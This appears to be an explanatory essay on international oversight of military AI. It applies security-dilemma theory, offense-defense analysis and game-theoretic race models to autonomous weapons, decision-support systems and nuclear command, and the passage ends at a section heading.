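# International oversight of military AI and the security dilemmas it creates among states

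## What military AI is and what a security dilemma is

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that predicts when a truck will need repair to software that steers a missile. International oversight of military AI is what states do together to limit those uses, such as agreeing on principles, exchanging information or signing treaties. Much of the public debate is about civilians and whether a machine should ever choose a person to kill. A country that adopts AI to protect itself may also frighten a neighboring country, which then adopts AI of its own, and neither ends up safer. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It makes oversight harder because a state that feels threatened will be slow to accept limits on its own forces.

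### Four uses of AI in armed forces

A rule written for one use of military AI can miss the others entirely, so it helps to keep four of them apart.

An **autonomous weapon** identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle. The person does not choose the specific target and probably cannot know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. A clear example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that warships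 use to shoot down incoming missiles.

A weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The ICRC, for example, counts landmines as autonomous weapons. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under a human supervisor who can intervene. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and the ICRC (2026) has urged states not to weaken the current UN draft's characterization of them.

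An **AI-guided weapon** uses AI to find, track or strike targets, with or without a human approving each strike. The term covers many autonomous weapons, but also a drone whose operator picks out a tank on the video feed and approves the attack, after which software keeps the drone locked on to the tank. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. But the ICRC points out in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that a software update or a change in military doctrine can turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. Satellite photographs would not show such a change.

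A **decision-support system** recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. It produces an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation from satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds or mobile phone signals. Groza, one of the programs Russia has developed during its war in Ukraine, is a modest example. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a tool for range and firing calculations. The person using the system is often the weak point. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which is worst under stress. A rule that only requires a human in the process would still allow an officer to act as a "human rubber stamp" and approve whatever appears on the screen.

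**Command and communications systems** carry warnings up to commanders and orders down to forces. US officers interviewed for TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hoped that AI would help orders arrive quickly and securely. The nuclear part of these systems is called NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). In the United States it comprises, by some estimates, 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Together they must detect an attack, let the president confer with advisers, and get the president's orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the governing standard as the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always be usable exactly as ordered and never be usable without the president's authorization.

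The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Software that searches satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch would be a typical example. Participants in a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on gave a similar account. The more immediate danger is that a wrong or misleading warning reaches a person who has only minutes to judge it. Neither account describes a machine with authority to launch.

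### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each worries about being attacked, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst, even if no group is planning an attack. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". Herz thought the predicament was as old as human society and saw the atomic standoff of 1950 as its extreme form.

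*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which one state makes itself safer make other states less safe, a definition that later scholars adopted. Private individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows, but an army or navy built for defence can usually also be used to attack other states.

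Two peaceful states may arm even if both would prefer to stay disarmed, because neither can be sure of the other. Jervis supposes that each state most wants both to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while the other is not, its third is for both to be armed, and its last is to be disarmed while the other is armed. Each will therefore disarm only if it expects the other to, and there are many reasons for doubt. The other government may misunderstand the situation or suspect that its partner will lose its nerve. New leaders with different aims may come to power, and no government can bind its successors. Once the doubt is large enough, arming becomes the sensible choice even for a state that would have preferred not to, and its arming confirms the other side's doubt. Jervis thinks the fear of being disarmed while the other is armed drives the dilemma more than anything else, so states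 that could survive being cheated can be more trusting.

Governments make things worse when they take their own good intentions to be obvious. If our weapons plainly threaten nobody, the reasoning goes, then a neighbour who objects to them must be planning something. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, applying this reasoning to the NATO treaty in 1949: any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. (Weapons differ in how much alarm they cause, and Jervis also worked out a test for that, which turns on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell the two apart.)

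The standard illustration of the security dilemma is naval building before 1914. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany's overseas trade and possessions whether or not Britain meant any harm. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that it could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Both countries' concerns were reasonable. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26 (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912 because neither government would sign anything to its own disadvantage.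 In Bönker's judgement, the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it created distrust that left less room for diplomacy.

### When one side does mean harm

Bönker's history also shows why the term "security dilemma" should be applied carefully. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted to use it to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world empire. British alarm therefore partly reflected Germany's actual aims. The rivalry combined a security dilemma with a real conflict of interest, as most rivalries probably do.

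In a pure security dilemma, both states would accept the status quo. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes it as the explanation of how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" still end up in competition and at war. A state that intends to conquer its neighbour has no such compatible goal, and reassurance will not satisfy it. The two situations call for opposite responses but can look alike from outside, since an insecure state and an aggressor both buy weapons. If a government treats a frightened rival as an aggressor, it gets an arms race that nobody wanted. Mistaking an aggressor for a frightened rival can be worse. Jervis's example is British policy toward Hitler. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, British leaders thought he was seeking limited and legitimate corrections, and followed a policy that might have worked well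 on a less ambitious Germany.

Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones as a fairly low-risk way to test whether a rival will keep its word. Each side can then see at every step whether the other has complied, and loses little if it has not. A patient aggressor may still honour the small bargains while preparing to break a large one. But a rival that breaks small commitments it could easily have kept has given a useful warning.

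### Arms races, arms control and the law

An **arms race** is a competition in which rival states build up forces in response to one another. Two states that both spend more, but not in response to each other, are not in an arms race. By this definition, the Anglo-German race started later than the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 might suggest. Bönker shows that until well after 1906, Britain built warships mainly because it feared France and Russia and had to meet the needs of a global empire.

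**Arms control** is agreement between states to limit the number, type or use of weapons. It normally needs **verification**, the collection and judging of evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Jervis thought inspection could ease a security dilemma considerably where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a state's future intentions, but it relieves the immediate worry and gives warning. The inspected parties most fear **breakout**, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. A **confidence-building measure**, such as a notification, a hotline or an exchange of practice, lowers the risk that states will misread each other without limiting any weapons.

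**Crisis stability** is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Among nuclear powers, it depends largely on **second-strike capability**, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI could strengthen or weaken crisis stability. Better early warning might give leaders more time to decide, while AI that finds and tracks a rival's nuclear forces might make the rival doubt that enough of them would survive to retaliate.

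Two more terms come from the technology industry, which builds much of the AI that armed forces now want. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A **safety framework** is a firm's published rules on which tests a model must pass, and which safeguards it must have, before the firm develops it further or releases it.

**International humanitarian law** (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to AI in war. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the expected military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make these judgements and answer for them, even when they give technical tasks to a machine. Proposals for new rules often require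 **human control**, meaning that people exercise judgement and control over a weapon's use and effects, but states dispute the exact wording.

### What oversight can mean

The loosest form of oversight is a set of voluntary principles. In 2023, the US government issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which other states could endorse without taking on any legal duty. Even voluntary commitments can be hard to secure. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of the 85 states attending the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

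Governments can also make public commitments on a single point. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the US government's own policy, which promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it, and so appears to cover the warning systems that already use AI. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems in general. General Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind states. The United Nations recorded the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted against, although all three say that human control is their own policy. Whatever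 their reasons, these votes suggest that a state's willingness to announce a restraint is poor evidence that it will accept the same restraint from others.

Binding law can exist without inspectors. International humanitarian law (IHL) leaves each state to review the legality of its own weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectorate, yet the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts it among the more successful cases, because states agreed on it before armies had widely adopted the weapon. The ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. In August 2026,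 Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, renewed their joint call for new international rules.

The strictest form of oversight is a treaty that sets limits and provides for inspectors to check them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Inspections are attractive in a security dilemma because each state fears keeping to a limit that its rival has secretly abandoned. But this is also the most intrusive form of oversight, and much of what inspectors would need to see in an AI system is software that armed forces keep secret.

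Anyone who designs oversight, or judges a design, has to work through a series of decisions, and the early answers constrain the later ones:

1. Does a given system make rivals less secure?
2. Are the states concerned in an arms race, and if so, of what kind?
3. Does AI make crises more likely to escalate?
4. What can the AI systems already used in war teach?
5. Should states try to slow development?
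6. How early should technology firms take part, and in what role?
7. Which systems and uses should the rules cover?
8. In which forum should states negotiate, and which states have to be there?
9. How will the parties check that others comply?
10. What can reduce the danger before a treaty exists?

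## Judging whether a system makes rivals less secure

In Jervis's test, how much alarm a weapon causes depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether other states can tell forces built to defend from forces built to attack. He had tanks, forts and missiles in mind. The test also applies to AI, but defence is much harder to tell from attack when so much of what matters is software.

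### The two questions and the four cases

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis separates the question of spending from that of timing. On spending, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann similarly define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory compared with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Where defence is cheaper, each side can offset the other's buildup with a smaller one, so the competition dies down.

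The timing question is whether a state is better off striking first or waiting, given the forces both sides already have. Unprotected missiles create an incentive to strike first, because their owner must fire them before an enemy destroys them. A state can be in a strong position financially but still face this pressure, so an assessment must consider both money and timing.

If others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming them. A government planning an attack then reveals its intent by building offensive weapons, and negotiators know which weapons to ban. In practice the distinction is hard to make. Diplomats argued about it in the disarmament talks between the world wars, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought a rough comparison was often still possible.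 Forts pose little threat because they cannot move, while long range, mobility and reliance on surprise make a weapon more useful for attack.

The answers combine into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first. | A security dilemma exists, but a milder one. Both sides can be reasonably safe at the same time. |
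| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get warning and must watch closely. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders misread the technology. They expected whoever moved first to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading. An assessment therefore has to cover what a rival believes about a system as well as what the system can do.

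Nuclear weapons reverse which systems count as offensive and which as defensive. No state can fend off a full nuclear attack, so each relies on its second-strike capability. A missile aimed at a rival's cities is defensive, because firing it makes sense only as retaliation. A missile shield or a method of finding submarines is offensive, because a state that had either could strike first and hope to escape retaliation.

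### What AI does to the answers

Software makes it hard to see what a weapon can do. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI is harder to count, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same balance of forces and each conclude that it would win. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology needs visible plants with few other purposes, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical.

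Secrecy adds to the problem. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models in 16 countries, and notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used them without human oversight. A planner who cannot find out has to prepare for the worst plausible case. This is probably the best-founded argument that AI makes states less secure, because it depends on the nature of software and not on a forecast.

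If machine speed let one side disable the other's command posts within minutes, the side that waited might be unable to respond at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly, and that AI-based intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Rendall and colleagues add that automation leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Speed can also help the defender, as a fast interceptor does. It becomes dangerous when a fast strike could destroy something valuable that its owner could not hide or replace.

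AI may also make it politically easier to start a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments hesitate to attack partly because their own soldiers will die, and that autonomous weapons remove much of this restraint. Invading a much weaker country then causes less anger at home. Small clashes between equally powerful countries also become easier to start, and any of them may grow. They assume, in the weapons' favour, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. Even so, the danger increases as the weapons improve, because better machines replace more soldiers.

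This political prediction is hard to test. Once a clash has begun, losing a drone could also make a government less likely to escalate, since it has no dead crew to avenge. Jervis's questions would miss the problem because they concern whether an attack would succeed, and a war can become easier to start without becoming easier to win. Assessing AI-guided weapons therefore requires a separate question about casualties.

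Some of the effects should be stabilizing. AI could improve early warning and make interceptors cheap enough that attacks fail more often. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human decisions. Because AI can both stabilize and destabilize, asking whether "AI" favours attack is too broad. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours even within cyber conflict. Analysts use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the likelihood of attack, the cost of defending and the amount of damage, and whichever side it favours, the aim is still to shift it further towards defence. For someone designing oversight, this suggests asking whether a particular system shifts the balance towards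 attack or defence.

### Aggressors and large numbers

Offensive realists, who hold that states take power when they can because they can never be sure of one another's intentions, doubt that the test is much use. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes their view that trying to signal peaceful intent through the choice of forces is doomed, because aggressors have reason to conceal what they want. The forts Hitler built in western Germany give this view some support. They were defensive, but they freed Germany to threaten its eastern neighbours. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once the forts were complete and France could not enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

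Given this objection, the test can establish whether a system threatens a rival, but not whether its owner means harm. Buying only defensive systems does not prove that a government is peaceful. But the distinction between attack and defence is still useful when a rival is aggressive, because a verified limit on offensive weapons takes away some of its means of attack, whatever its aims.

Judging a system is also difficult because the balance between offense and defense may shift as both sides' forces grow. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an army trying to break through a defended border. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. In one example, the border has ten points, an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them, and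 at most one unit of force can usefully fight at a single point. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, with four 0.8, and with five none. Growth on both sides helps the attacker at first because it can exploit more gaps, but further growth helps the defender close them.

The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws, where better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, until defenders find nearly all of them. Missile defence seems to lack the later stage, in which defenders benefit. If *A* missiles attack and *D* interceptors defend, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and *Q* is the chance that an unstopped missile hits its target. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of success,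 and every surviving missile hits, then ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty. The defender cannot simply pack interceptors closely enough to block every missile, because they would get in one another's way.

These models are deliberately simple, and real attackers and defenders adapt, but the models still give good reason to distrust a verdict that omits quantity. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) adds a complication with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because deterring attacks then takes very large forces. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This ranking counts the cost of armaments as well as the cost of war, so someone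 who cared only about preventing war might rank the cases differently.

### Four systems

Before applying the test, settle who is deploying the system, where, in what numbers and against whom. Then ask:

1. What does the rival rely on to stay safe, and can the system reach it from where its owner has placed it?
2. Must the rival spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar spent on the system?
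3. In a crisis, would either side lose by waiting?
4. What could the rival observe that would separate defence from preparation for attack?
5. Does the system let its owner start a war with fewer of its own soldiers at risk?

**Drone interceptors** are small aircraft that software steers into incoming drones. They come close to the doubly stable case when they are placed around a state's own cities and power stations and lack the range to cross the border. They then threaten nothing that a peaceful rival needs, and their owner loses little by waiting. But they can support an attack if they travel with an armoured column. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without air defences covering the battlefield, although an anti-aircraft missile looks purely defensive. A rival can often tell the two uses apart, because fixed sites look different from launchers on trucks behind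 tanks.

Interceptors that stop nuclear missiles, however, can make rivals less secure by weakening their ability to retaliate. The United States plans to build a missile shield called Golden Dome. FPRI (2026), a US foreign policy institute, judged that its interceptors would provide an "expensive yet brittle defense" that adversaries could easily circumvent, while encouraging them to respond in destabilizing ways.

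**Attack swarms** are large groups of cheap drones that coordinate to overwhelm a target's defences. By almost every test, they make rivals less secure. A swarm may cost far less than the warship it could sink, it gains from surprise, and it puts few of its owner's soldiers at risk. A rival would also struggle to tell what a stockpile was for. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it, aimed to field thousands of uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months, and such vehicles can scout, escort crewed aircraft or attack. For now, swarms belong in or near the doubly dangerous case.

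Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that the advantage will shift towards defence once both sides have enough drones. Unlike interceptor missiles, defending drones can hover in place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote this in 2019, when the military swarms known to be in development carried no weapons, and they noted that guns might matter more than defensive swarms. Even if they are right, the years before defence catches up would be dangerous.

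**Target-recommending software**, a type of decision-support system, is the hardest to judge because it has no range or explosive power of its own and speeds up whatever weapons an army connects to it. Connected to short-range artillery behind a border, it helps to stop an invasion. If the same program is connected to long-range missiles and given the locations of a rival's airfields and command posts, it could make a simultaneous surprise attack on them more practical, yet the two arrangements look alike from outside.

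A promise that a human approves each strike does little to reassure a rival if, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue, that person increasingly just presses a "go" button with "minimal insight" into what the system is doing. Since the software itself reveals so little, an assessor should look at the weapons connected to it, their range, and the kinds of target the army practises striking. Long-range weapons and exercises against command posts would put the system near the doubly dangerous case.

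**AI that tracks submarines or mobile missiles** directly threatens second-strike capability. Jervis considered a world, which he thought unlikely, in which both sides relied on missile submarines and both became very good at hunting them. States there could tell attack from defence, but attack would have the advantage. Even then, the distinction is imperfect because navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships.

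Recent assessments of the threat to submarines disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will materialize in the coming decades. Of the technologies examined, only AI processing of the sounds that underwater microphones pick up would improve detection, and the improvement would be gradual. In the abstract of a talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez dismisses most of the rest because quantum sensors do not address the current obstacles, and searching from space or with lasers would require advances far beyond what seems plausible.

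*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a system in which radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites would search the upper 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The same radar satellites could locate mobile launchers on land. The paper argues that expense has always been the obstacle, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth. A country far ahead in AI could then afford the whole system, while its rival could not afford the countermeasures.

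The disagreement is mainly about whether submarines are protected by physical limits on detecting them or by the expense of doing so. Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold saving look ambitious. Research and overheads account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two example rocket companies, so if AI eliminated both, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale thinks some of it could, because an instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Sanchez's forecast is also open to doubt, because it covers decades and draws on the AI methods in unclassified research, which may lag behind what navies have.

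Besides finding submarines, an attacker would have to destroy them all within minutes, along with the silos and mobile launchers, and stop whatever survived. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even AGI could not make such a strike reliable, because nobody could rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A disarming strike on a large, well-prepared nuclear power therefore seems unlikely in the near term.

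Smaller or less prepared forces are more vulnerable. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel hunted down Iran's mobile launchers and missile stores. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves only tens. It is unclear how much AI contributed, so the campaign is better evidence of how vulnerable launchers are than of what AI adds. CSIS also considers China's forces much more vulnerable to a disarming strike than a count of their weapons suggests.

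Fear of a military technology can do damage before the technology works. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a capability, whatever its real state. The German broadcaster DW reports that the developers of a Chinese AI system for hunting submarines hope to link it to drone swarms, surface ships and underwater robots. A rival could worry about this without proof that it will succeed. Pimpale expects frightened nuclear powers to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as sensors report an attack. A pledge to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would not remove their fear of losing their weapons. Tracking systems therefore deserve negotiators' attention even if Sanchez is right about the sea.

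### How a diagnosis goes wrong

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to judge the hardware and ignore how its owner deploys it. The negotiators of the 1922 naval agreements avoided this. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan. An assessor can check for this mistake by imagining the system in another place, or connected to a different weapon, and asking the five questions again. If the answers change, the limit should cover deployment too, because a limit on the system alone would not address the danger.

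Governments that assume their good intentions are obvious will misjudge how threatening their weapons look to rivals, and Jervis expected this mistake even with anti-submarine weapons. It helps to have someone answer the questions from the rival's side, using only what the rival can see. If the rival starts buying decoys, dispersing its launchers or keeping missiles on higher alert soon after a system appears, the system has probably alarmed it, whatever the owner intended. General growth in the rival's military budget is weaker evidence, because other enemies or domestic politics may explain it.

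A correct assessment can also go out of date. The effect of fifty interceptors around a capital is a poor guide to the effect of fifty thousand. Assessors should repeat the test when numbers increase several-fold, when new software changes what a weapon can attack, or when the owner moves it within reach of something vital to the rival.

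## Telling whether states are in an arms race, and of what kind

A military AI system can make a rival state less secure without starting an arms race, because the rival may not respond, or may be building the same thing for its own reasons. When two states do respond to each other, the remedy depends on why they are hurrying. If each would test its weapons properly once it knew the other was doing so, good evidence about testing may be enough. If each would cut corners on testing even then, evidence will not help, and an agreement has to penalize doing so.

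### Careful testing or rushing

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can separate these two situations. Suppose two states are developing the same AI-guided weapon. Each must either test it carefully or rush it into service, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
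|---|---|---|
| **State tests carefully** | 3 | 1 |
| **State rushes** | 4 | 2 |

A state that rushes scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also rushes. Because rushing is better in both cases, both states rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a **prisoner's dilemma**. Reassurance cannot solve it, because even a state that is certain its rival will be careful gains by rushing.

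Now suppose that a badly tested weapon may fail in battle or hit its owner's troops, so that rushing alone is worth only 2.5. If one state takes care, the other now does best to take care too, which is worth 3. If one rushes, the other still does best to rush. This is a **stag hunt**, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Jervis gave his two peaceful states the same order of preferences. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

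What a state should do then depends on its confidence in the rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful:

- Testing carefully is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average.
- Rushing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* on average.
- Testing carefully is better when 1 + 2*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

A state should therefore be careful once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. At 60 per cent, rushing still has the higher expected payoff, 2.3 against 2.2, so two governments can both rush even though each would prefer that both be careful and thinks the other probably will be.

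In a stag hunt, anything that raises confidence past the threshold can work, such as exchanging test standards or inviting observers. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust also helps. If a state keeps a proven older weapon in reserve, and this raises its payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5, the threshold drops from two-thirds to one-half.

Ending a race that is a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. If inspectors catch half of all rushing, the penalty must exceed 2 points to outweigh the one-point gain. Repeated rounds can also discourage rushing. A state that rushes against a careful rival gains one point in that round, but it loses one point in every later round if the rival starts rushing too. This works only if later rounds matter, and they would not if one state gained a lead large enough to decide the contest.

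The same competition can also change type as the technology advances. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms, though the model may also apply to states. While the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe might be, provided that winning brings a big enough advantage. Growing danger alone may therefore not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

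### What race models find

The two-by-two game leaves out how many rivals there are, what they know about one another and how much a small lead is worth. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the first two in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

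Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 2 and hostility is at its highest, meaning that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any team's skill, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own skill** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows everyone's skill** | 42% | 67% |

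More rivals usually mean more danger. A team in a field of five wins less often, so it has less to lose from making its own victory riskier. (The exception is a race in which skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.)

A team that knows a rival is just behind can judge whether cutting corners would help, which it could not do if it had no idea where it stood. This seems to count against openness between states, though that conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

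*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption for a race between two states. It adds a quantity called decisiveness, *m*, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. The leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead)). A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, so luck matters a great deal, and a 95 per cent chance when *m* is 6.

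Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with hostility near its maximum, openness reduces the danger when *m* is below about 6 and increases it above that.

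The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 has been used to illustrate the danger of a close, visible race. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme before the launch, but he did afterwards, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. Such cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since nobody measured decisiveness beforehand and many other things changed at the same time.

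The effect of a gap between rivals also depends on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technologies, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the same work as finding that a wide gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A government that expects a large lead to reduce the risk should therefore first consider how much its rival fears losing.

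These models are of limited use for military AI, partly because they assume that somebody wins a prize. Most military AI offers no such prize. A better drone gives an advantage only until the other side copies or counters it, so decisiveness is probably low. A reliable way of finding a rival's missile submarines would be closer to a prize, and so would AGI if it gave its first owner a lasting lead.

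The other assumption, that a disaster hurts everyone equally, fits an accidental nuclear war. But a drone that misidentifies targets may kill its owner's soldiers, which gives the owner a selfish reason to test it. This makes competition over ordinary weapons more like a stag hunt. The incentive to test offers less protection where the harm would spread to everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states sacrifice more safety when the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because neither state then controls the whole risk.

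### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

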